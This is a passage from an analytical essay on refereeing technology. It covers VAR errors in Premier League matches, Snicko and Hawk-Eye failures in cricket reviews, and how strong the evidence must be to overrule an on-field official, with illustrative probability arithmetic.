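The referee's "Cheers, mate" was that kind of answer. If he had replied "offside confirmed, free kick to Tottenham", England would have heard the word "offside" while looking at a picture of an onside player, and would probably have noticed the contradiction before the free kick was taken. Readback can fail, because people sometimes hear what they expect to hear, but it would have added only a few seconds to the check.

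PGMOL's requirement to consult the assistant VAR is a cross-check within the video team, not a readback between the VAR and the referee. The check could help if the assistant remembered the on-field decision. But when the operator first asked Cook, the assistant VAR, whether he was happy, Cook said "Yeah", even though the operator had just mentioned the offside decision. To be useful, the confirmation has to state the on-field decision, the finding and the resulting ruling. If the VAR asks only "Are you happy?", the assistant can agree without comparing them.

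The new communication protocol is closer to readback because it covers what the referee and the video team tell each other about the on-field decision. English cricket's rules already require the on-field umpire to state the original decision at the start of a player review. In football, the referee could also state the original decision, the VAR could repeat it, and the referee could repeat the final ruling before allowing play to restart.

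### A goal that the flag had correctly ruled out

Manchester City were playing with ten men at Manchester United on 13 September 2026 when Joško Gvardiol hit a low cross in the 60th minute. City's Enzo Fernández dived to head it but missed. Erling Haaland scored behind him at the back post, and an assistant referee flagged for offside.

Semi-automated offside technology showed Haaland three centimetres onside (Babalola, 2026, *EPL*). The outstretched boot of United's Patrick Dorgu had kept him onside (Milton-Bell, 2026, *Refereeing decisions steal the spotlight in contentious Manchester derby*). The VAR, Matt Donohue, also checked Fernández, who was clearly in an offside position, but neither the sensor in the ball nor the replay showed a touch. Donohue recommended a goal, referee Michael Oliver awarded it, and City won 1–0.

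An attacker in an offside position can commit an offence without touching the ball. The law, as quoted in Defector's *The Premier League Has Its First VAR Disaster Of The Season* (2026), covers a player who clearly attempts to play a ball close by, if this affects an opponent, or who takes any other obvious action that clearly affects an opponent's ability to play the ball. United's Lisandro Martínez said that marking Fernández had left Haaland free. "I went to him because he was in front of me," he said. According to Defector, Fernández's dive probably affected the goalkeeper, Senne Lammens, too.

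Martínez had an interest in saying so, but the refereeing body agreed with him. Within hours, Pro Ref said that the VAR "did not recognise the likely impact" of Fernández's position and should have recommended an on-field review, so that Oliver could watch the replay himself. Pro Ref was admitting that Donohue had left out a step, but it did not say what Oliver should have decided. Two days later, Howard Webb, Pro Ref's chief refereeing officer, said, "This goal should've been disallowed."

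The Premier League's review panel, which assesses the most important decisions in each round, also found unanimously that the VAR's intervention to award the goal was incorrect, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Premier League Manchester Derby Offside Error*. The panel said that Donohue should have recommended a review for a "missed subjective offside", meaning one that depends on judgement. The panel had more time than Donohue and knew about the controversy, but he did not need hindsight to see Fernández dive.

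The assistant was wrong to flag Haaland, who was onside. But the goal should still have been disallowed because of Fernández, so Oliver would have reached the right decision by following the flag. The accurate measurement removed the mistaken reason for disallowing the goal, and Donohue did not properly consider whether there was a valid one.

His mistake was different from England's at Tottenham. Donohue knew that the on-field decision was offside, and the referee understood that Donohue was recommending a change. If Oliver had repeated the message back as "Haaland onside, no touch by Fernández, goal", it would have matched exactly what Donohue meant. Readback checks whether two people understand a message the same way, not whether the message addresses the right question.

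### When "no touch" ends the check too early

During the match, the league's official account explained that Fernández was in an offside position but "didn't play the ball". This was accurate, but Milton-Bell pointed out that it left out the rest of the law, which includes other tests for whether an attacker has committed an offence.

Pro Ref's statement described how the check should have continued. If Fernández had touched the ball, he would have been offside on the facts alone and the goal could not have stood. Because the sensor showed no touch, any offence was a matter of judgement, and Donohue should have considered whether Fernández had affected Martínez or the goalkeeper. Instead, he largely treated the reading as enough to rule out an offside offence.

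This also affected who made the decision. Donohue presented the incident as two facts, Haaland's position and the absence of a touch, so Oliver had no prompt to go to the pitchside screen and judge the incident himself. No official had properly considered the question that mattered, which was about Fernández. The assistant had flagged for Haaland, so there is no sign that anyone on the field had ruled on Fernández.

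The instruments may have made this mistake more likely. They gave Donohue a definite answer about Haaland's position and the touch, but nothing in the system could measure whether Martínez would have moved differently without Fernández. A VAR can also defend a measurement more easily than a judgement. The flag had a similar effect because it made Haaland's position the first thing to check. Webb said that Donohue became "super-focused" on Haaland, which either the instruments or the flag could explain.

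Defector went too far when it blamed the system more broadly and argued that a VAR can only really deal with the objective part of the offside law. VARs may recommend an on-field review for a matter of judgement, and Pro Ref said that Donohue should have done so. Officials also rule on interference without help from a sensor. In November 2025, an assistant referee flagged a Liverpool goal at Manchester City because he thought that Andy Robertson, who was offside, could have affected the goalkeeper, and the VAR supported the decision.

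However, that case also shows why officials may prefer a measurable question. The BBC's *Panel split over disallowed Liverpool goal at Man City* reported that the review panel voted 3–2 that the assistant should not have given offside. The panel also voted 3–2 that the VAR was right not to intervene, since a VAR may correct only a clear and obvious error. Five people with replays and plenty of time could not agree about Robertson. A VAR has to judge the same kind of question during a match, and may find it easier to ask whether there was a touch.

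Milton-Bell recalled a similar dispute over a Manchester United goal against Manchester City in 2023, when Marcus Rashford ran towards a through ball from an offside position and left it for Bruno Fernandes to score. Rashford's involvement, like Fernández's, was contentious because an attacker can influence defenders by going for the ball, whether or not he reaches it.

One remedy is for the VAR to say aloud, before recommending a goal, whether each attacker in an offside position touched the ball, tried to play it or affected an opponent. Donohue would then have had to give a judgment on Martínez, and Oliver or the assistant VAR might have disagreed. But officials who answer the same questions many times a week may start saying "no" automatically.

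A stricter rule could require an on-field review whenever an attacker in an offside position clearly tries to play a nearby ball and the team then scores. The VAR could no longer rule out a review just because the attacker didn't touch the ball. This would cause more delays, including some for goals where the attempt obviously affected nobody. The referee would at least consider whether the attempt affected anyone, though the split over Robertson suggests that this would not guarantee the right answer.

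More precise tracking would not have helped in either match. England's picture was already clear, and Haaland's exact position did not affect whether Fernández interfered.

### Why the other reviewers did not help

According to a report by The Athletic, relayed by Zemour in *Les coulisses de l’incroyable fiasco de la VAR sur le but d’Haaland*, the assistant VAR, Blake Antrobus, sat beside Donohue, and part of his job was to challenge Donohue if he followed the wrong procedure. Pro Ref managers and VAR staff were also watching live from an operations room, with a direct line to the VAR that they could use if a decision looked clearly wrong or if he had missed something essential. The derby was the only Premier League match being played at the time, yet nobody corrected the error.

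Webb said that Donohue had "tunnel vision" and that it was up to the rest of the team to pull him out of it. That is reasonable to expect, but their focus may have been just as narrow, because Donohue was leading the check. If he asked whether Fernández had touched the ball, they could all look carefully, agree that he had not, and feel that they had done their job.

The requirement for a VAR to confirm the outcome with the assistant was meant to prevent another case like Díaz's. If it still applied in 2026, Donohue and Antrobus could have followed it perfectly at Old Trafford and still not noticed that there was another question to ask, because they would have been comparing their answers to the same one.

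Suppose three people review a wrong decision, and each has a 10% chance of missing the error. If their misses are independent, meaning that one person's miss doesn't make the others more likely to miss it too, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Suppose that in 5% of cases all three are given the same wrong question and certainly miss the error, while in the other 95% they still miss independently. The chance that all three miss becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%, which is about 51 times the 0.1% chance when their misses are always independent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for VAR teams.

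Adding a fourth reviewer who works in the same way would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.1% to 5.0%. If the existing reviewers all asked the same wrong question in 1% of cases instead of 5%, the rate would fall to 1.1% with no extra staff. The money for a fourth reviewer would therefore be better spent on getting the existing ones to look at the incident in different ways.

Assessing each reviewer separately would not reveal the problem, because each one's record looks the same whether the misses are shared or independent. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors, and half of those misses come from the shared question. All three then miss about 5% of errors together. When one reviewer misses an error, there is a 50% chance that the other two miss it as well, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

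The Premier League's reviewers seem far from independent. The review panel counted 18 VAR errors in the 2024–25 season, most of them missed interventions, according to the BBC's *Fulham and Wolves wronged by VAR*. If three independent reviewers each missed 10% of errors, 18 joint misses would imply about 18,000 wrong decisions, an average of 47 a match over 380 matches. By comparison, the panel reviewed only 19 key refereeing decisions across the league in the round that included the 2026 derby.

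So the reviewers must each miss more than 10%, or they often miss the same things, and we can't tell which from the total of 18. Some of those errors were probably disagreements about judgement, and the total excludes mistakes that an assistant or the operations room caught in time. Pro Ref would need to record those caught mistakes too to work out how much each layer adds.

The timing of the two failures also suggests different remedies. In the Díaz case, the operator and the operations room both noticed the error, so a ten-second pause before the restart might have saved the goal. At Old Trafford, a pause would have helped only if someone had used it to ask about Martínez.

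Giving people different tasks could encourage that. While the VAR measures the goalscorer's position, the assistant could look only at the other attackers and decide whether any of them affected a defender. Staff in the operations room could watch the goal and write down any reason to disallow it before hearing from the VAR. They would all still share training and camera angles, so their mistakes would never be fully independent.

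Pro Ref could test this on recorded incidents without delaying any matches. Some teams would hear the VAR's reasoning as they watched, and others would record their own view before hearing it. If the second group more often noticed players like Fernández, staff in the operations room should form their own view before listening to the VAR.

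## Can the supervisor tell when the machine's evidence is wrong?

The video officials at Tottenham and Old Trafford had correct measurements, but officials can receive false evidence that looks normal. This evidence can be harder to notice than a system that gives no output, because officials still have a picture on the screen and a routine for reading it. Cricket has some of the best-documented cases, partly because broadcasters let viewers hear the third umpire's reasoning.

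### The edge that the review missed

On 17 December 2025, Australia and England began the third Test of the Ashes, their long-running cricket series, at the Adelaide Oval. Australia's Alex Carey had scored 72 when he tried to cut a ball from Josh Tongue. England's wicketkeeper, Jamie Smith, caught the ball and appealed. The umpire, Ahsan Raza, ruled not out, and England asked for a review.

The Real-Time Snickometer, usually called Snicko, showed a prominent spike three or four frames before the ball passed the bottom edge of the bat, according to *England mull complaint after Snicko error as supplier takes 'full responsibility'* (Roller, 2025). The third umpire, Chris Gaffaney, said the spike was "before the bat" and that there was "a clear gap, no spike". He upheld the decision, and Carey went on to make 106.

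After play, Carey said he thought there was "a bit of a feather" (a very faint touch) "or some sort of noise" as the ball went by. Warren Brennan, founder of BBG Sports, which supplies and operates Snicko, then said the operator "must have selected the incorrect stump mic for audio processing". The company took full responsibility. The match referee gave England their review back the next morning, but the not-out decision stood.

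Brennan said "the only conclusion" to draw from Carey's admission was that the wrong microphone had been used. He did not say the company had found the mistake in its own records. If Carey had kept quiet, BBG might have had no reason to look for a mistake. England's bowling coach, David Saker, had already complained that Snicko's calibration was "out quite a bit", but a team that has just lost a review has an obvious reason to complain.

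### How sound and picture line up

Light from the bat reaches a camera almost instantly, while sound travels at about 343 metres a second. If the bat is 1.5 metres in front of the batter's stumps, the sound of a touch reaches the microphone there after about 4 milliseconds. The stumps at the bowler's end are 20 metres from the batter's, so the same sound takes about 54 milliseconds to reach that microphone. At 50 frames a second, or 20 milliseconds a frame, the near microphone is about a fifth of a frame behind the picture and the far one is nearly three frames behind.

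The supplier calibrates the sound before each day's play, the former international umpire Simon Taufel explained in the cricket publication Wisden (2023). Officials then accept a spike that appears as the ball passes the bat or up to one frame later. Taufel was defending a decision to give Australia's captain, Pat Cummins, out on a spike that appeared when the ball already seemed to have passed his bat. He said the extra frame allows for the time the sound takes to reach the microphone. On the figures above, that takes only part of a frame, but the contact can also fall between two frames.

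A ball travelling at 120 km/h covers about 67 cm in a fiftieth of a second. A spike within the accepted margin can therefore appear beside a picture with a wide gap between bat and ball, which helps explain why correct decisions can look absurd on a stadium screen.

A late spike in the audio has an innocent explanation. But a microphone cannot record a touch before it happens, so an early spike means that either something else made the noise or the sound and picture are out of sync.

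Sky Sports' *Snicko operator admits mistake led to incorrect Alex Carey not out decision* reported that the sound had come from the microphone at the bowler's end, and that the resulting delay put it out of sync with the picture. That delay would explain the approximate size of the error but not its direction. An extra 50 milliseconds of travel would make the spike two or three frames late, but this one was three or four frames early. The software may have corrected for one microphone's delay while using sound from the other, which would make the spike appear too early. BBG's statement did not address this, so it is hard to tell whether choosing the microphone more carefully would prevent a repeat.

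### What the third umpire could have worked out

Taufel said on television that he had never seen such a spike unless the bat hit the pad or the ground, or the ball hit the pad. *England, umpire expert suggest faulty technology saved Carey* quotes him as saying that this time there was "absolutely nothing else out there". His gut feeling was that Carey had hit the ball and that the calibration was off.

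Gaffaney's phrase "no spike" obscured this possibility. If the microphone had recorded nothing, that would have been evidence against an edge. But it recorded a loud noise with no visible source, and something must have caused that noise.

Suppose an edge and a miss were equally likely before the review. If Carey missed the ball, an unexplained noise just before it reached him might occur once in 1,000 deliveries. If he hit it, the sound might be misaligned badly enough to put the spike that early once in 200. The early spike would then be five times as likely after an edge as after a miss, so the chance of an edge would be five in six. But if the sound were that badly misaligned only once in 5,000 deliveries, the chance would be one in six. The numbers are invented, but they show why the third umpire needs to know how often the equipment goes wrong before he can interpret a strange result.

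Even 83% might not have been enough for the "high degree of confidence" that the ICC's older protocol and the ECB's 2026 rules both require. According to Taufel, overturning a not-out decision requires either a clear deflection off the bat or a spike when the ball is beside the bat or up to one frame past it. Gaffaney had neither. Michael Atherton, commentating for Sky Sports, said Gaffaney "gave the only decision he could give", which seems right as far as the wicket was concerned.

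However, before giving it, Gaffaney could have told Raza that there was a loud noise in the wrong place and that nothing in the pictures explained it. Under both sets of rules, the third umpire must not withhold factual information that might help. But Raza had already decided once that there was no edge, and might well have done so again.

A better option was to ask the operator which microphone the sound came from. The ICC's older protocol also provides for an independent technology expert at every series that uses DRS, and that expert could have asked the same question. The rules allow this question but don't require it. Their instructions for failed technology help only someone who knows that the technology has failed.

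### Late spikes and disputed gloves

Smith had already been involved in a Snicko dispute in the first Test at Perth in November. He tried to pull a short ball from Brendan Doggett, the umpire ruled not out, and Australia asked for a review. The third umpire, Sharfuddoula, looked at one replay and said, "as the ball passes there is nothing there", Wisden reported. After about five minutes, he gave Smith out based on a Snicko spike just after the ball had passed the bat.

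Taufel thought that the decision was correct and that Sharfuddoula's only mistake was taking so long, according to Wisden (2025). A spike one frame past the bat was conclusive under the instructions for Snicko. But Sky Sports reported that officials had justified the decision by citing a possible two-frame gap between sound and picture. According to Wisden, officials also consider the frames on both sides of the spike, which seems to permit a slightly early spike.

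The frame margin for edge detection should be published. The ICC's older protocol and the ECB's rules set their lbw distance limits to the centimetre, but neither includes a frame margin for edge detection. Wisden suggested that the rival product UltraEdge might have led to a different decision from the same pictures. If so, whether a batter is out can depend on which company the broadcaster hired.

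Two more disputes followed on the second day at Adelaide. In one, with Smith on 16, a ball from Cummins flew up to Usman Khawaja at slip, a fielding position beside the wicketkeeper. The on-field umpires referred the catch to Gaffaney, who consulted Snicko and suggested that the ball had hit Smith's helmet. The Australians were sure it had hit his glove, which counts as part of the bat. A stump microphone picked up Australian bowler Mitchell Starc saying, "Snicko needs to be sacked." According to RNZ's *'Snicko' technology under fire again in Ashes test* (2025), it was also unclear whether Khawaja had caught the ball before it touched the grass. "Not out" might therefore have been right even if the ball had hit Smith's glove.

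Two overs later, Gaffaney gave Smith out caught behind for 22. Roller (2025), in *'Snicko needs to be sacked'*, put the spike one frame after the ball had passed the bat, which is within the margin, but Sky Sports put it one frame early. Gaffaney followed the protocol if Roller is right, but if Sky Sports is right, he accepted a smaller version of the mismatch that had saved Carey the day before.

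Neither dispute was settled by an admission like Carey's, so they are weak evidence of how often Snicko was wrong, but they show how quickly people stopped believing it. Former Australia captain Ricky Ponting said umpires had told him they couldn't trust the system and sometimes had a gut feeling that a result was wrong.

### A false ball path in Lahore

On 22 February 2024, in the Pakistan Super League, Rilee Rossouw of Quetta Gladiators missed a sweep against Islamabad United's Salman Ali Agha and the ball hit him. Umpire Aleem Dar gave him out lbw on 11, and Rossouw asked for a review. SA Cricketmag's *Hawk-Eye error saved Rossouw* (2024) reported that the ball-tracking display showed the ball hitting him outside the line of the stumps and going on to miss them, so the officials reversed the decision. He finished on 34 not out, and his team won by three wickets.

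The picture had caused surprise when it appeared on the big screen. According to Wisden, replays suggested the ball would straighten, but the display showed it turning sharply. The next day, Hawk-Eye admitted to the Pakistan Cricket Board that an operator had put the wrong data on air. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the system had tracked the ball correctly. The true result was "umpire's call" for the point of impact and "hitting" for the wicket, so Dar's decision would have stood.

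The error in Lahore was in one respect more damaging than the one at Adelaide, because the false evidence overturned a right decision instead of failing to correct a wrong one. Cricket protects the on-field decision when evidence is doubtful, but that protection never applied because the display showed a complete path with a clear answer.

The third umpire could have checked part of the display against the replay, because cameras film where the ball bounces and where it strikes the batter. The display showed the ball striking Rossouw wholly outside the line, but the true reading put part of it inside. That difference may be hard to see at normal speed, though it should be easier to notice when the display shows a sharp turn that the replay doesn't.

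According to ProPakistani, Hawk-Eye also said that if its staff had followed the usual process, the correct data would have been available "only a few seconds after" the wrong data went out. The result surprised Dar. If he or the third umpire had asked the operator to confirm that the path belonged to this delivery, the right decision might have stood after a ten-second delay.

### Asking again or using another sensor

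Rechecking the supplier's own data could have exposed both mistakes in time. In Lahore, the right path was already in the system. At Adelaide, the operator could have processed the sound from the other microphone. These were errors of selection, which a second look can catch quickly and with little effort if somebody asks a question that makes the operator check a setting, such as which microphone the sound came from.

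A second look helps much less when the fault is in the calibration or the software, because the operator will run the same data through the same process, get the same wrong answer and trust it more. The supplier also has a commercial reason to defend its product, although both BBG and Hawk-Eye admitted their mistakes within about a day.

An independent sensor can expose such faults because it measures something else. Hot Spot detects heat, so a misaligned microphone cannot affect it. BBG supplies both products, which shows that two sensors can measure independently even when one company runs them. Roller reported that Australia's host broadcaster, Fox Sports, had stopped using Hot Spot after "constant criticism" and doubts about its reliability in hot weather. A warm mark on Carey's bat would have been strong evidence of an edge, but on a hot day in Adelaide the absence of a mark would have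 been much weaker evidence that he had missed the ball.

Ordinary replays can also serve as the second sensor. At Melbourne in December 2024, India's Yashasvi Jaiswal tried to pull a ball from Cummins, and the on-field umpire ruled not out. Snicko showed no spike, but Sharfuddoula saw the ball change direction as it passed the bat and gave Jaiswal out. Taufel defended the decision in NDTV Sports' *On Yashasvi Jaiswal DRS Controversy, Real Reason Behind No Spike On 'Snicko'* (2024). He described a "hierarchy of redundancy" in which an umpire who sees a clear deflection needs no other technology to confirm it.

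Brennan told a reporter that some glancing contacts make no noise and that probably only Hot Spot could have settled this one. He may be right, but if a batter can touch the ball silently, every flat trace is weaker evidence of a miss than it appears, including those from reviews nobody disputed.

Cricket could add another check using equipment it already has. The sound of a touch on the bat should reach the microphone at the batter's end about 50 milliseconds before the one at the bowler's end. If the software displayed both traces, a third umpire could look for two spikes with that gap and tell roughly where the noise began. A swapped microphone would reverse the order of the spikes. The sound of a very faint edge might not carry 20 metres, so a missing second spike would prove little. But if Sky Sports is right about which microphone recorded Carey's edge, the sound of that edge did carry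 far enough.

### Who chooses and who pays

The host broadcaster, rather than the people who rely on edge detection, chooses the product from those the ICC has approved and pays for it. According to Roller, Snicko is understood to be the cheaper of the two established products. InDaily's *‘Careers are on the line’* (2025) describes the other, UltraEdge, as more accurate but cites no test. The Australian players' union argued that the ICC or the home boards should pay instead of the broadcaster.

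The match referee has the formal power to remove a technology that proves unreliable, even during a match, but using it would have been difficult at Adelaide. The ICC's older protocol makes approved edge detection a minimum requirement for DRS, and BSS's *Cricket Australia boss slams technology as Snicko confusion continues* noted that the ICC requires DRS in the World Test Championship. Removing Snicko with nothing to replace it would have put all player reviews at risk, including lbw reviews that did not depend on sound.

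*Starc calls for ICC to foot the DRS bill* (Malcolm, 2025) reports that there was no provision for changing supplier mid-series, so Snicko was due to stay for the last two Tests. Australia's domestic Twenty20 league was using UltraEdge that summer. The Australian and English boards said they would press the ICC to review its protocols and its practice of leaving broadcasters to pay. Two ICC committees must approve any such change.

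BBG promised steps to prevent a repeat, but disputes over sound continued after that series. *Bangladesh boss opening day to frustrate Australians* (2026), a report on the Darwin Test that August, mentions another "DRS audio controversy". The ECB's March 2026 rules approve only UltraEdge for edge detection in English domestic matches.

In October 2026, New Zealand Cricket announced that a third product, Sonic, had approval for India's tour of New Zealand after independent assessment in consultation with the ICC. Sonic is an edge detector made by the ball-tracking company Virtual Eye. The approval covered only that tour, according to IANS's *'Sonic' technology to be part of DRS for first time* (2026). Independent testing is a better basis for choosing a system than price. But Virtual Eye also became the supplier of all the review technology on the tour, so a third umpire who doubted one of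 its readings would have had to rely on the same company for the others.

### When doubt is the mistake

Third umpires could also make wrong decisions by trusting their instincts more. At Perth, Sharfuddoula's first impression was that there was nothing there, and if Taufel is right about the margin, acting on that impression would have produced the wrong decision. The Jaiswal decision carries the opposite risk, because a ball can swing after it passes the bat, and an umpire who mistakes swing for a deflection will overrule a microphone that was correct.

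Correct readings are also far more common than false ones, so most of the readings that even a perceptive umpire doubts will be correct. Suppose 10 readings in 1,000 are false, and the umpire doubts half of the false ones and 5% of the correct ones. He then doubts 5 false readings and about 50 correct ones. If he overrules the machine whenever he has doubts, he corrects 5 errors and creates about 50. If he asks for a check instead, he causes about 55 short delays, but most of the correct readings stand.

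The right to doubt should therefore have a stated trigger and a limited effect. For edge detection, the trigger could be a spike outside the permitted frames with no visible source. For ball tracking, it could be a bounce or impact point that does not match the replay. The third umpire would then have to ask the operator to confirm which microphone or delivery the evidence came from, and to show the second trace or path. If the check found a fault, they would use the corrected evidence. If it found none and the mismatch remained, they would report the evidence as inconclusive and the on-field decision would stand.

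At Adelaide, that trigger would have applied, and the check would probably have found the edge. In Perth, the spike was within the margin Taufel described, so Sharfuddoula would have had no grounds for further delay. In Lahore, the result would have depended on whether the third umpire could see the mismatch, which takes practice. Taufel has helped introduce specialist television umpires in a Twenty20 league in the United Arab Emirates, but the ICC had not done the same by the time of the Carey decision. Its third umpires also work as on-field umpires in other matches, so they have less chance to learn what a faulty reading looks like.

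## How strong must the evidence be to override an official, and do officials use the last word?

Even when the equipment is working normally, its evidence may only slightly contradict the original decision, so rule-makers have to decide how strong the evidence must be to change it. Tennis sets no threshold. If the system puts the ball one millimetre out, the ball is out, whatever the line umpire called. Cricket sets a numerical margin for lbw. Football requires a "clear and obvious error", except on factual matters such as offside positions.

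### A tennis ball one millimetre out

The tennis rule is the easiest to apply and gives the same answer for two balls that land in the same place, but that answer is less certain than it looks. If Hawk-Eye's errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), its average error of 3.6 mm corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5 mm. A ball reported as 10 mm out would then really be out about 99% of the time, and a ball reported as 1 mm out would be out about 59% of the time.

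The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected to this in *Sport-decision aids and the "CSI-effect"* (2012), arguing that cricket used Hawk-Eye well and tennis used it badly. Tennis shows spectators Hawk-Eye's estimate as if it were exact, while cricket's rules allow for its uncertainty. The "CSI effect" is the worry that jurors who watch television crime dramas expect too much of forensic science.

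They make a good case for changing the display, but a weaker one for changing the decision. In a challenge match, the rules could let the line umpire's call stand whenever the reading fell within, say, 5 mm of the line. This would help only if line umpires did better than the system on those balls. When a serve lands one millimetre from the line, a person watching from several metres away is unlikely to be right much more than 59% of the time. With live calling, there is no earlier call to fall back on. The screen could still show a band of uncertainty around the mark without changing who wins the point.

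### Two results for the same ball

Predicting a ball's path in an lbw review is harder than measuring where a ball bounced, so there is more reason for cricket to allow a margin for error. The ICC's playing conditions for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup divide the tracking result for the wicket into three categories. "Hitting" means that the centre of the ball would have passed inside the outline of the wicket. "Umpire's Call" means that the ball would have touched the wicket, but with its centre outside the outline. "Missing" means that the ball would not have touched the wicket.

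A "not out" decision changes only if the result is "Hitting", which means at least half the ball was on course for the wicket. An "out" decision changes only if the result is "Missing", assuming the ball bounced and struck the batter in line. If the system predicts that the ball would just clip a stump, the umpire's decision stands either way. Two batters could therefore miss identical balls and get different final decisions because their umpires first ruled differently.

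A cricket ball has a radius of about 36 mm. Suppose the system predicts a half-ball hit, with the centre of the ball passing over the outer edge of a stump. The ball would have missed only if its true path was more than 36 mm further out than predicted. If the prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 25 mm, that is 1.44 standard deviations, and the chance of a real hit is about 92.5%. With a standard deviation of 10 mm, the chance is above 99.9%. Both standard deviations are illustrative, since the ICC's rules contain no error figure.

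| Predicted path of the ball's centre | Chance of a real hit, 25 mm standard deviation | Chance of a real hit, 10 mm standard deviation | If the umpire said "not out" | If the umpire said "out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 mm inside the stump's outer edge | 98.5% | Above 99.9% | Changes to out | Stays out |
| On the edge | 92.5% | Above 99.9% | The point where changes begin | Stays out |
| 18 mm outside | 76% | 96% | Stays not out | Stays out |
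| 36 mm outside | 50% | 50% | Stays not out | The point where changes begin |
| 54 mm outside | 24% | 4% | Stays not out | Changes to not out |

The rule protects "not out" more strongly than "out". With the 25 mm figure, tracking overrules "not out" only when a hit is at least 92.5% likely, but it overrules "out" as soon as a miss is more likely than a hit. To protect "out" as strongly, the rule would have to let it stand until the system predicted a miss by 36 mm. The name "umpire's call" is slightly misleading, because the rule protects the batter as well as the umpire. The distance limits also favor the batter, since they can preserve a "not out" when the ball strikes the batter far from the stumps but never preserve an "out".

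The same kind of margin applies to the point where the ball struck the batter, but not to the bounce. If the centre of the ball landed outside the line of the leg stump, the batter is not out, even if the umpire thought otherwise. Cameras film both the bounce and the impact, so neither has to be predicted the way the path to the wicket does. Uncertainty about that path can justify a margin at the wicket, but it does not explain why the ICC has one for the impact and none for the bounce.

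### How the margin moved

Until 2016, overturning "not out" required the centre of the ball to fall between the middle of the off stump and the middle of the leg stump (the two outer stumps), and below the bottom of the bails. *'Umpire's Call' overhaul for DRS* reported that the ICC then moved the side boundaries to the outside of those stumps, which widened the zone by half a stump, or about 19 mm, on each side. On the 25 mm assumption, the change lowered how likely a hit had to be to overturn "not out" at the sides from 98.6% to 92.5%.

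In April 2021, the ICC raised the top of the zone from the bottom of the bails to the top. Previously, balls just clipping the bails had been left to the on-field call (Muthu, 2021, *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*). Both changes helped bowlers. According to the ICC, the zone has followed the outline of the stumps and bails since June 2025, so it should no longer include empty space beside the bails.

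Viewers can see these boundaries, and "half the ball" is easier to explain on a stadium screen than a standard deviation. However, the margin stays the same even though the likely error varies between deliveries. If the system misjudges the ball's direction by half a degree, the error at the wicket is about 9 mm when the ball had one metre left to travel and about 22 mm when it had two and a half. A margin that grew with distance would give similar protection in both cases, but the present rule uses a single margin with a sudden cut-off for long distances.

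The ICC has also changed which decision the margin protects when a review raises a second way of being out. Suppose the umpire gives a batter out caught behind, but the review shows that the ball hit the pad without touching the bat. The third umpire then has to consider lbw. The older text of the ICC's *Men's ODI Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, its protocol for one-day internationals, treated the batter as not out, so lbw required a finding of "Hitting". The 2026 T20 rules use the umpire's original decision as the default, so the batter is now out even if the ball would only have clipped the stumps.

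But this umpire thought the ball had hit the bat, and so may not have considered whether it would have hit the stumps. The new default gives weight to an opinion about lbw that the umpire may never have formed. It does keep the procedure simple, because an "out" remains an "out" throughout the review.

### Does the umpire's opinion deserve the weight?

Virat Kohli, then India's captain, said in 2021 that umpire's call was "creating a lot of confusion". He suggested giving the batter out if any part of the ball was hitting the stumps, according to *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks*. *'Umpire's Call' in focus as part of laws debate* reported a split in the cricket committee of the MCC, the London club that writes cricket's Laws. Some members wanted to disregard the original decision on review, because the public found it confusing that the same ball could be out or not out. Others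 valued the human element and the traditional benefit of the doubt.

The ICC kept the rule. Anil Kumble, who led its cricket committee, said that DRS was meant to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role as decision-maker, "bearing in mind the element of prediction involved with the technology". He gave two reasons, one about the umpire's authority and one about the technology's accuracy, and better tracking weakens only the second.

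For example, suppose tracking predicts that a ball's centre would pass 18 mm outside the stump. With the 25 mm error, tracking alone gives a 76% chance of a hit. Suppose also that the umpire said "not out" and that umpires are right about 80% of such balls. If the umpire and the tracking err independently, combining them lowers the chance of a hit to about 45%, so letting "not out" stand is slightly better. If umpires are right only 70% of the time, the chance is 58%, and "out" would be better.

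In general, the umpire's opinion should prevail on a given ball only if the umpire is more likely to be right than the tracking. With the 10 mm error, tracking alone makes the same hit 96% likely. Umpires would then have to be right more than 96% of the time on balls that barely touch the wicket, which are among the hardest they face. So the accuracy argument for the present margin is weak if the real error is close to 10 mm, but reasonable if it is closer to 25 mm. The ICC could make this much easier to judge by publishing the tracking error for different kinds of delivery.

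The benefit of the doubt is a better reason for a margin, but it doesn't require the result for the same ball to depend on the umpire's original decision. Cricket could require a half-ball hit for "out" in every lbw review. That would be consistent and still favour the batter, but it would reverse many "out" decisions on clipping balls that probably would have hit. Kohli's proposal would produce fewer wrong decisions than this rule if the tracking is good, but it would sometimes give a batter out when a hit was only slightly more likely than a miss.

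Cricket also shows less uncertainty than Collins and Evans's praise might suggest. The rule allows for doubt, but the third umpire is not allowed to answer in probabilities, and the display still shows one path. A viewer sees the ball clip a stump and then sees "not out". If the screen showed a band of possible paths, including some that missed, the result might look less arbitrary.

### Wrong, but not wrong enough

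Football cannot set a margin in millimetres for a foul, so its lawmakers expressed the threshold for overruling a referee in words. The IFAB's *VAR protocol* for 2018/19 already used the phrase "clear and obvious error". The referee has to rule first, so there is always an original decision for this threshold to protect, even if it is only to let play continue.

The Premier League's review panel applies this standard when it assesses the officials. Three of its five members are former players or coaches, and the league and Pro Ref supply one each. The panellists first vote on whether the referee was right, the Premier League explains. If they decide the referee was wrong, they vote on whether the error was clear and obvious enough for the VAR to intervene. Mitchell reported that in September 2026 the panel decided the referee was wrong to award a penalty for Ezri Konsa's challenge on Dan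 Ballard, but that the mistake was not clear and obvious. By the panel's reasoning, the VAR was therefore right to let the penalty stand.

The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026) reports that the key match incident (KMI) panel assessed 27 decisions from that round and found six of them wrong.

| On-field decision | Votes that it was wrong | What the VAR did | Panel's view of the VAR |
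|---|---|---|---|
| Goal to Liverpool, with Frimpong judged onside | 5 of 5 | Disallowed it for offside | Right, 5–0 |
| Penalty for Maatsen's foul on Saka | 5 of 5 | Changed it to a free kick just outside the area | Right, 5–0 |
| Penalty for Alisson's challenge on Williams | 3 of 5 | Left it | Right, 5–0 |
| No penalty for Bogle's challenge on Schade | 4 of 5 | Left it | Right, 3–2 |
| No penalty for Maatsen's challenge on Guimarães | 5 of 5 | Left it | Wrong, 5–0 |
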